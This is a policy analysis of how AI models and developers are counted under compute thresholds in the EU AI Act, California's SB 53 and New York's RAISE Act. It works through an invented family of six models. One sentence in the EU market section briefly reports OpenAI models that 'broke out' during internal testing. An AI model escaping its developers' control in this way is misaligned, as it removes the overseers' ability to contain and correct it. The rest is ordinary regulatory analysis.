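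If A had a similar pattern and assigned all its research compute to M-reason, the model's total would be about 5 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^26. That is probably too high, since Denain and Wu measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. A single experiment may also benefit several later models, and any division of its compute between them would be arbitrary. Excluding research compute avoids this problem for developers and regulators, but two models with the same official total may have needed very different amounts of research.

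### Totals for the six models

The table applies three sets of rules to the invented example. It assumes that M-mini starts from random weights and learns from private, reusable data. All figures are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Epoch AI | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| M-chat | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| M-reason | 8.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| M-mini | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
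| M-law | 8.0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| M-med | 8.0 | 8.01 | 8.01 |

If all six count as separate models, none is above 10^26 on Epoch AI's figures, while M-reason and M-law are above it on the other two measures. Five or six models are above 10^25, depending on whether M-mini is included. M-law passes 10^26 only because its total includes the pre-training that company A paid for. Company B itself contributed 3.2 × 10^25.

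Erben and colleagues thought the European threshold should rise to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted regulators to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their projection of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP was too uncertain to plan with. Across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, its intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007. Epoch AI's list of 33 models, with up to 22 more, suggests that the low end was much closer to the actual number for 2025.

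### Checking a developer's figure

A regulator can compare a developer's two estimates with each other and with the electricity that training used. Erben and colleagues would treat a discrepancy of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. This test would expose a developer that hid most of a training run, but it could not settle M-reason's case, where a quarter of the total is in dispute. A dishonest developer could also make its figures consistent.

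Cloud companies can provide independent evidence, since they know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. These records give only an upper limit on training compute, because the customer may have used the chips for other work. The limit would be especially loose for a project like Olmo 3, where experiments used more compute than final training. Some developers own their data centres or have close ties to the cloud company, and others could split a run between several providers. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators the authority to demand such records.

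Finding undeclared training runs requires different methods. The study suggests keeping a register of large computing clusters, making cloud companies check the identity of their biggest customers, and protecting employees who report violations. Regulators could also look for models that perform much better than their declared compute would predict, although this test would also flag efficient developers. Chips that logged their own training work would give stronger evidence, but the technology did not yet exist in 2025.

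For a model as close to a threshold as M-reason, the regulator needs the developer's own records of each training stage. The Commission expects developers to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty in the result.

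## Applying the European Union's definition

Company B has the legal duties of a model provider for M-law only if M-law is a new model rather than a version of M. B must then document M-law and answer to the European Commission for its risks. Misclassifying it can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

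### Why the legal definition differs from a technical one

Describing M-law as a descendant of M is enough for a technical definition, but a legal definition has to connect each model to a provider. The provider is the company that develops the model (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission, the provider of any general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

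Providers also need to know before training ends whether a model will pass the systemic-risk threshold, because they must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips for a large run in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. A definition based on behaviour, like the one Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer, could not be applied that early.

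The Commission wanted a test that was easy to use because many companies have to check whether the rules apply to them. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but the most suitable one at present. The law applies only to models on the EU market.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain how it interprets the definition. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their compute thresholds are indicative, so an unusual model still needs an individual assessment.

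### Is it a general-purpose AI model?

A model normally qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This largely settles whether image and video generators count, which Kumar and Manning had left open a few months earlier. The Commission includes them because they can produce a wide range of content, although it considers language models more versatile.

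The test has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech passes it, but is not a general-purpose model because it does only one thing. The European Commission says a music generator and a model that sharpens images are not general-purpose models either. But an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP qualifies as general-purpose.

In April 2025, the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* proposed a limit of 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final one, based partly on small models with about a billion parameters. The Commission later decided that the examples below 10^23 were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. Raising the limit relieves many small developers of duties but makes no difference near the frontier.

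The consultation paper also suggested that a model trained only on code might be too narrow to qualify. The final guidelines drop this example and treat code as a kind of text, so the developer of a coding model would now find it harder to claim an exemption.

All six models in the invented example are far above 10^23 FLOP, and nothing suggests that the legal and medical versions have lost M's general abilities.

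### Is it a systemic-risk model?

The Act classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise as models improve, but the compute threshold is fixed, so the presumption will increasingly cover models well behind the frontier.

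A notification must include the estimated compute to two significant figures and an explanation of how it was estimated. The developer can submit it months before the model's planned release and may still cancel the model. The number of notifications in a year will therefore differ from the number of releases that forecasters count.

The AI Office first planned to ask for an advance estimate of pre-training compute only. A developer planning 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 FLOP of post-training would then have had no reason to notify before the run started. Under the final guidelines it should, because the planned total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is above the 10^25 threshold.

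A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safety measures as an argument, since a model with good safeguards still has risks that its provider must manage.

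For example, M-mini's official total with private training data is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1/85 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which would help A's argument. But M-mini learned from M, and the total excludes M's compute, so M-mini may perform much better than expected from its total. A would have to submit the benchmark results that show this.

The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers a rebuttal. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification.

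The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. For example, if A took M-mini below the threshold by publishing its training data, the Commission could still designate M-mini. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons.

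A count of models above 10^25 FLOP can overestimate or underestimate the number of models legally classified as having systemic risk, because successful rebuttals remove models from that category and designations add them. As algorithms improve, compute will become a less reliable indicator of which models are the most capable, so both rebuttals and designations should become more common.

### Is it on the EU market?

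A developer places a model on the EU market by making it available there for the first time, whether as a download, through an API or inside an app. This applies wherever the developer is based, even if the model is free. The European Commission also counts some internal uses, such as running a model in a process essential to a service for other people.

A model that its developer supplies only outside the EU still counts as being on the EU market if a customer builds it into a product, such as an app, and sells that product in the EU. The developer is the model's provider unless it has clearly ruled out European use, in which case the customer is. A forecast that excludes every model released only in China would therefore be slightly too low.

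The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, argues that this leaves a structural gap. The OpenAI models that broke out in July were in internal testing, so according to the analysis it is debatable whether duties such as safety testing and documentation applied to them.

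The gap is smaller for models that later go on sale, because the Commission expects providers to assess systemic risk from the start of pre-training. A recital also states that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", although recitals are not binding. The law is much less clear about models that never leave the laboratory. Even so, in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

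### Was it there before August 2025?

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP ends in mid-2025, so the later deadline applies to nearly all of those that reached the EU. A forecast of total releases includes them, although they create less immediate work for the AI Office.

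The later deadline covers a model throughout its lifecycle, including updates. V3.2 counts as the same model as DeepSeek-V3, so if V3 was on the EU market before the cut-off, V3.2 appears to share its 2027 deadline, even though it came out about a year after V3. A competitor that released a newly pre-trained model on the same day as V3.2 would have had to comply immediately. The rule therefore gives developers a temporary reason to keep improving old base models.

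### Two official answers on versions and new models

The AI Office and the Commission gave different answers within three months. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the April 2025 text was a "preliminary approach" and not a formal draft. The April text is still useful for comparison because it shows how much the number of models depends on one paragraph of guidance.

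Both texts start a new model with each large pre-training run. They differ on everything that happens afterwards.

| Change to an existing model | April 2025 consultation | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| By the original developer | New model for ordinary duties above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and for systemic-risk duties above about 3 × 10^24 | Always the same model |
| By another company | The same two limits, plus a separate test for models that cross 10^25 FLOP | New model above a third of the original's training compute |

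The April limits are a third of the thresholds for general-purpose models (10^22 FLOP at the time) and systemic-risk models (10^25 FLOP). The same variant could therefore count as a new model for documentation purposes but as a version of an existing model for risk assessment.

Under the lower April limit, many updates would have counted as new models. For example, if the chips that pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 ran at 40% of the H100's peak speed, the extra training for V3.1 took roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 60 times that limit. Under the July guidelines, V3.1 is part of V3 because DeepSeek made both.

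Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, confirms that the one-third threshold in the final version applies only to downstream companies. Fine-tuning by the original provider never creates a new model, whether before or after release. DeepSeek's 15 releases in 2025 and 2026 would count as updates to four models, and counting pre-training runs also gives four.

### Applying both texts to the six models

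Suppose all six models reach the EU market after August 2025. M-mini starts from random weights and learns from private data, as before.

| Model | April 2025 consultation | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| M | New model, systemic risk | New model, systemic risk |
| M-chat | New model for ordinary duties only | Part of M |
| M-reason | New model, systemic risk | Part of M |
| M-mini | New model, systemic risk | New model, systemic risk |
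| M-law | New model, systemic risk | New model, systemic risk |
| M-med | New model for ordinary duties only | No new model |
| Systemic-risk models | 4 | 3 |
| All general-purpose models | 6 | 3 |

The April and July counts of systemic-risk models differ because of M-reason. A used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to develop it, about nine times the April limit. Under the July guidelines, the amount doesn't matter because A also developed M.

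M-law is a new model under both texts. B used 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than a third of M's 8 × 10^25 FLOP (about 2.7 × 10^25). Since M is a systemic-risk model, M-law is presumed to be one too. B must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for systemic-risk models, although its ordinary documentation only has to cover its changes to M.

M-med met neither of the April paper's two tests for systemic risk in models changed by another company. The first applied if the original was already a systemic-risk model and the change used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but C used only 10^23 FLOP. The second applied if the original was not a systemic-risk model and the combined compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. M-med's total is 8.01 × 10^25 FLOP, but M was already a systemic-risk model. C would still have become the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model, because 10^23 FLOP is about 30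 times the lower April limit.

C uses about an eight-hundredth of M's compute, well below the one-third limit in the July guidelines, so it does not become a provider. But the limit is only an indicator of whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If C removed M's safeguards, the Commission could argue that the change was significant despite the small amount of compute.

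Whether M-mini counts as a separate model depends on how A makes it. If A starts from a cut-down copy of M, the July guidelines treat M-mini as part of M, so there are two systemic-risk models. The April paper would still have counted M-mini separately, since A used at least 6 × 10^24 FLOP to change it. Even if A starts from random weights, it could argue that distillation is further development of M. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate, but does not say when a distilled model begins its own lifecycle.

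### How the one-third rule works

The European Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. With the standard formula, training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes 6PD operations, and later training on d tokens takes 6Pd. The ratio is

6Pd / 6PD = d / D

so the number of parameters cancels out. For ordinary training of the whole network, the rule asks whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. M's pre-training used 26.7 trillion tokens, which puts the limit at 8.9 trillion.

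This rule treats large and small models equally only if they were trained on similar amounts of data. A company could train M on another 8 trillion tokens without becoming a provider, but it would become one by training a model that started with 2 trillion tokens on another 1 trillion. The limit for M, 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, is also well over twice the amount at which the Act presumes that a whole model poses systemic risk.

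The result can also depend on which version the modifier starts from. If B fine-tuned M-reason instead of M, the original would have a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the limit would rise to about 3.7 × 10^25. B's 3.2 × 10^25 would then be too little to make M-law a new model. Even if B started from M, it could argue that the higher limit applies because M and M-reason are legally one model. The guidelines do not specify which total to use when a model has several versions.

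If the modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify M. This is below the normal limit but above the fixed one, so the company becomes a provider only if A keeps M's compute secret and the company cannot estimate it. The legal count of models can therefore rise when original developers keep their compute secret.

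Who counts as the modifier is not always obvious either. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may matter, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API. If B made M-law that way and A kept the weights, the Commission might treat A as the modifier. M-law would then be another version of M.

The April paper's second test has no direct replacement. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total passes 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original, so the second company does not normally become a provider. The AI Office had included the test because nobody would otherwise have assessed the model's systemic risks in such a case. The gap affects original models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, since adding a third or less to a smaller model cannot bring the total to 10^25. The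 Commission could still designate such a model, but someone would first have to notice it.

In July 2025, the Commission thought that few modifications would pass the one-third limit yet, but it expected more to do so later. Composer 2 now seems to be an example, because if Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot, it used nine times the limit. Composer 2.5 is harder to classify, because Cursor started again from the same Kimi checkpoint. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which Cursor did not carry out. The guidelines do not specify when a downstream modifier's second model is separate from its first.

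### Why the Commission counts by lifecycle

The Commission defined "model" broadly because techniques such as merging and compression blur the boundaries between models. A provider must keep its documentation up to date and assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, so a new version should still be documented and assessed, even though it does not need a separate set of documentation.

The rule is stricter for other companies because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee what they will do. A can evaluate M-reason before release, but it may never see M-law. The limit for modifiers is high, however, because the European Commission wants most companies to be able to fine-tune models without taking on a provider's duties.

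The number of models under the EU's definition is therefore a poor measure of the AI Office's workload. M-reason adds nothing to the count, yet it may require as much evaluation as a new base model. A developer that releases ten strong variants from one training run could create more work than one that pre-trains two models and leaves them unchanged. The office would need to track major updates as well as models to plan its staffing.

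### Objections to the definition

Outsiders have trouble telling which releases count as the same model. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) examined the summaries of training content that providers must publish. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. A single summary may be enough if Luna is the base model for Sol, but the researchers could not establish whether Luna is the base model. They plan to treat such releases as separate models in future because Luna and Sol are both leading frontier models.

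Providers also divide their models differently. Google published one document each for broad families such as Gemini Pro, even where the researchers saw significant differences in training. Anthropic and the French developer Mistral published separate summaries for members of the same family, and these often showed important differences, including when each model reached the market. Under the same law, one company's model family can therefore have a single public entry while another's has several.

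The researchers found 39 summaries and consider another 20 missing, for a total of 59. This is probably the closest thing to a public count of general-purpose models whose providers already have duties in the EU, but its units are inconsistent and it depends on the researchers' judgement about which models need a summary. They found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the office enforces concepts that providers partly define for themselves, including "frontier". She proposes a public taxonomy that would show these choices without dictating them. For counting models, the most useful addition would be a record of which releases each provider treats as one model, and why.

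Uuk reports that signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including compute figures. The one-third rule makes such checks more urgent because it requires reliable compute figures for both the original model and the modification.

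The two objections affect a count differently. Better checks on compute would show which models pass a threshold, but M-reason would still count as part of M no matter how accurately A reported its training. The Commission would have to change its lifecycle rule to count M-reason separately.

### The rules in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation, amended the EU's AI Act. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and border control, and banned certain systems that generate sexual images without consent. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, shows no changes to the procedure for notifying, contesting and designating systemic-risk models.

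The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also appear to be unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), another law firm's update, dates their publication to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but both dates are probably errors. The guidelines' official page gives the date as 18 July 2025, and the 10^23 FLOP limit that Mayer Brown describes comes from that version.

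The threshold of 10^25 FLOP has been contested for longer. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The threshold appears not to have changed since. Anthropic has recommended the same figure for large developers in the United States, which may now make it harder to dismiss 10^25 as obsolete.

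When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Office opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These channels could help the office find undeclared modified models. The office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Huxiu notes that the Commission did not publish the full list.

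An official count should eventually be available, because Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published one. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how many notifications the Commission has received, whether any rebuttals have succeeded or how providers have grouped their versions. Even a published list might be incomplete, because the same paragraph protects trade secrets and confidential business information.

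The AI Office must already have at least a provisional list of its own. Mätzler reports that the Office's August requests included additional questions for the providers of systemic-risk models. To send those questions, the Office had to decide which providers those were.

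## Applying definitions from the United States and China

In Europe, Company A's reasoning model, M-reason, counts as part of M because a developer's own updates never create a new model. In California, M-reason is the only one of A's four models above the legal threshold. California also places its duties on developers, which makes it possible to count companies as well as models. China's official figures are counts of services.

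### California's definition of a frontier model

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. The enacted text, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Because integer operations count too, a developer cannot avoid the threshold by using integer arithmetic instead of floating-point.

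The total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material" modifications the developer makes to an existing foundation model. M-reason therefore has 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and is a frontier model, while M (8 × 10^25 FLOP) and M-chat (8.2 × 10^25 FLOP) are not.

Whether a variant passes the threshold can depend on whether A builds it on earlier variants. If A updated M three times in succession, using 10^25 FLOP each time, the third version would reach 1.1 × 10^26. If A instead made three separate variants directly from M, each with the same compute, each would have 9 × 10^25 and none would count. Routine updates to a base model just below the threshold can therefore produce a frontier model long after pre-training.

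The definition does not mention synthetic data or the parent model used in distillation. Neither omission changes how M-mini is classified, because its total is at most 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP even if A starts from a cut-down copy of M and counts the compute used to generate synthetic data.

### Modified models with no responsible developer

The duties in SB 53 apply to frontier developers. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or started to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use enough compute on it to pass the threshold. Company B does not meet the compute condition because it supplied less than a third of M-law's total of 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP.

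The table gives compute in units of 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

| Model | Total compute | Compute used by its maker | Frontier model | Maker qualifies as frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 8.0 | 8.0 (A) | No | No |
| M-chat | 8.2 | 8.2 (A) | No | No |
| M-reason | 11.0 | 11.0 (A) | Yes | Yes |
| M-mini | 0.6 | 0.6 (A) | No | No |
| M-law | 11.2 | 3.2 (B) | Yes | Probably not |
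| M-med | 8.01 | 0.01 (C) | No | No |

B would qualify only if M's pre-training, which A carried out, counted as B's own. The more natural reading is that it does not, because the law refers to the compute "the person has used", and that phrase would add little if everyone who trained a frontier model qualified automatically. A regulator might argue otherwise, because the threshold's technical specification includes the original training run. If B does not qualify, nobody has duties for M-law, even though it is a frontier model, because A did not make it. Under the European one-third rule, B would have the full duties of a provider.

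The number of frontier models could far exceed the number of frontier developers. If A let anyone download M-reason and 1,000 companies each fine-tuned it with 10^23 FLOP, the total compute for each resulting model would be above 10^26 FLOP. Under California's definitions, there would be 1,000 more frontier models but no more frontier developers. A forecast that tried to include all these models would be almost useless for estimating how many companies have legal duties.

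A modifier can still qualify if its own training uses enough compute. Cursor reportedly contributed three-quarters of the compute behind Composer 2. At that share, the model's total training compute would have to reach about 1.33 × 10^26 FLOP before Cursor's part passed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

The wording may also leave a loophole for corporate groups. California's law combines the revenue of affiliated companies, but its definition of a frontier developer does not expressly combine their compute. If one of A's subsidiaries pre-trained M and another turned it into M-reason, A could argue that neither had used 10^26 FLOP. A court might well reject an arrangement made only to avoid the law.

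### New versions of a frontier model

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, but it requires large frontier developers to explain in a published safety framework how they identify one. Developers therefore decide which of their modified versions require a report, and two companies could publish different numbers of reports for similar series of updates.

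M-reason needs a report because it is A's first model above the threshold. If A later improved it with another 10^24 FLOP, A's framework would determine whether the update needed its own report. The developer can include the report in a larger document such as a system card, the technical description that many laboratories already publish at release. Outsiders could roughly count frontier releases in California from these reports, but what counts as a separate release would vary between companies.

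SB 53 does not cover every model a frontier developer makes. A does not have to publish a report for M or M-chat, and Anthropic does not have to publish one for most of its 2026 Claude models, which are below the threshold. The law encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving such smaller models.

The law covers some models that the public never sees, whereas the forecasts leave out most internal models. A company can become a frontier developer as soon as it starts a sufficiently large training run. Large developers must also report to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, summarizing any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally.

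California's definitions may soon change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance whether it will qualify, how simple the test is, and whether an outsider can check the result. The department can only advise, so any change would need new legislation.

If California adopted the threshold of 10^25 FLOP that Anthropic recommends, M, M-chat, M-reason, M-law and M-med would all be frontier models. B would also become a frontier developer, because its own 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed the threshold, while C would remain far below it. Lowering the threshold would therefore add downstream modifiers as well as smaller original developers.

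### New York's changing definition

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original definitions.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the original Act covered models distilled from a frontier model. If A had distilled M-reason into a small model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the small model could have counted because it was distilled from M-reason, even though its own compute was far below 10^26 FLOP. The amended Act has no such provision, so a developer can now sell a distilled model that has much of a frontier model's ability without adding to the number of frontier models.

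The amendment also removed a spending test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the original Act as covering large developers that spent more than $100 million on compute. California considered a similar test in SB 1047, which its governor vetoed in 2024. In its later form, that bill covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost at least $100 million in compute.

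A cost test raises the effective compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler assumed that 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million, so $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. At that price, M-reason would cost only $77 million and so fall outside SB 1047. If the price halved in 2.1 years, as in the trend they cite, the threshold would rise to about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

The amended definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's wording on the 10^26 threshold, later modifications and the developer's own compute, and it gives the same results for all six models. However, New York defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which could close the loophole for A's subsidiaries. That wording might also cover A and B if they developed M-law as a joint project, but probably not if B only downloaded M.

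The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Large frontier developers will have to file a disclosure statement with a new state office, identifying the company, its owners and its contacts, and renew it every two years. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so New York should soon have an official count of large developers, but not necessarily of their models.

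That count will also determine what each company pays, because large developers must share the office's costs. A definition that covered more developers would divide the same budget among more companies.

### Federal thresholds that no longer apply

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the figure of 10^26 operations into American policy in October 2023. The order required developers to tell the government about models above that level, which it called "dual-use foundation models". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) points out that this term, the European "systemic risk" category and "frontier model" all describe the most advanced systems but are not synonymous. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 (CGTN, 2026).

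The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule issued in the last days of the Biden administration, used the same figure. It would have restricted exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, except weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework.

Kumar and Manning had published their forecast a month earlier and presented their 10^26 figures as a count of "controlled models" under the framework. Their interval of 45 to 148 models by the end of 2028 is still a forecast of models above that level, but no longer of models subject to an American export rule. Because of the exemption, it would probably have been too high for that purpose anyway.

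California's SB 53 uses the same compute threshold as the forecast, but the forecast does not apply to it directly because the law counts post-training compute, which Epoch AI's main compute figure leaves out. Its definition of a frontier model also includes fine-tunes by other companies, though most of these fine-tunes create no duties. Grouping the models by developer would also reduce the number.

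### The search for a federal definition

Congress does not appear to have enacted a replacement. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Khan writes that the federal government was still searching for an approach in June 2026. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had drafted a bipartisan bill, the Great American AI Act, and the White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI. OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law, possibly including California's definition.

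The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, expects legal definitions to diverge further. It wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition that is based on dangerous capabilities and could change as models improve. California's Department of Technology would have to consider any federal definition in its yearly review and align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

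The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement of September 2026, calls for companies that train and deploy "frontier models" to set up internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives no compute threshold or definition of that term. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, but each could still interpret "frontier models" in its own way.

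### Counting developers

SB 53 classifies a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have lighter reporting duties, according to a California Assembly analysis. For example, they must describe a model's intended uses and restrictions but do not have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

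A count of developers depends much less on when two models count as one than a count of models does. If A earns enough, it is one large developer whether its four releases count as one model or four. DeepSeek's 15 releases in 2025 and 2026 come from four pre-training runs and two product families, but DeepSeek is one developer. The three models with public estimates above 10^26 FLOP come from three developers, and ten more models from the same companies would not change the number of developers.

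The rule for adding up compute can still affect the count. A qualifies only because of M-reason, so the example would have no frontier developer under a law that didn't count post-training compute. The rule matters only for companies whose largest model is close to the threshold. If A trained another model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, its status would no longer depend on how M-reason's compute is counted.

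Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on the most advanced AI should generally apply to companies instead of particular models. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop such systems. As an example, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one.

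They argue in part that training compute is becoming a worse measure of capability. OpenAI released o1 shortly after the veto of SB 1047, and much of the model's improvement came from reinforcement learning and from extra computation while answering questions. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly would not have met SB 1047's threshold.

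They also expect training compute to become harder to define. If a model keeps learning after release, a regulator must decide whether the computation that serves its users counts as training. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, someone must decide whether later models that use it are also covered. Two states with the same wording could decide differently, and developers would have a reason to choose the interpretation that keeps their models below the threshold.

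Under their approach, a regulator would not need to define what counts as a new model. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems. It would also report important decisions between those dates, whether it called them a release, an update or a new combination of existing models. The regulator would then learn of A's work on M-reason whether or not A called it a version of M.

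SB 53 combines the two approaches. It applies to companies that train a large enough model, but some of the duties it imposes concern a company's general conduct, such as internal governance and the security of unreleased weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of design a sensible intermediate step but warn that it keeps some of the drawbacks of a compute threshold.

An article in Lawfare reports that the federal executive branch is considering a similar idea, a self-regulatory organisation for AI. The article proposes that the organisation's rules should bind every frontier developer. Membership would then depend on the definition of a frontier developer, so the number of model versions would again matter little.

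### Objections to regulating by developer

Companies could divide their spending among several legal entities to stay below a limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with such schemes in banking, labour and bankruptcy law by treating companies under common control as one. They also think evasion would be easy to notice because so few companies work at the frontier. Their reply is persuasive for the largest laboratories, but less so for a group of medium-sized firms that share the cost of one model.

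A more serious difficulty is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. If a cheap model could help someone build a biological weapon, a law aimed at the biggest spenders would not cover its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, but argue that the leading companies would still need special rules because the most advanced systems pose risks of their own.

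Spending also has to be defined. Suppose all of A's research compute for M-reason, including experiments, totals 5 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's price, that would cost $350 million to $770 million. Whether A passed $1 billion would then depend on salaries, data and other costs, and on how much of them A assigned to advanced AI. A spending rule avoids the question of which experiments belong to which model, but accountants still have to decide which of the company's costs belong to advanced AI.

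Revenue is easier to check, but it is a weaker indicator of work at the frontier. A well-funded start-up with no sales could train a very large model without counting as a large developer under California's definition, while an established company could come to count as one because an unrelated part of its business grew. Whether a company counts as a large developer does not change the number of frontier models.

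A count of developers is enough to forecast some kinds of regulatory work but not others. Six large developers that each assessed internal risks every three months would send California 24 summaries a year, however many versions they made. But the number of transparency reports depends on how many new or substantially modified models they release, so an office that reads every report would also need to forecast those releases.

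### China's count of services

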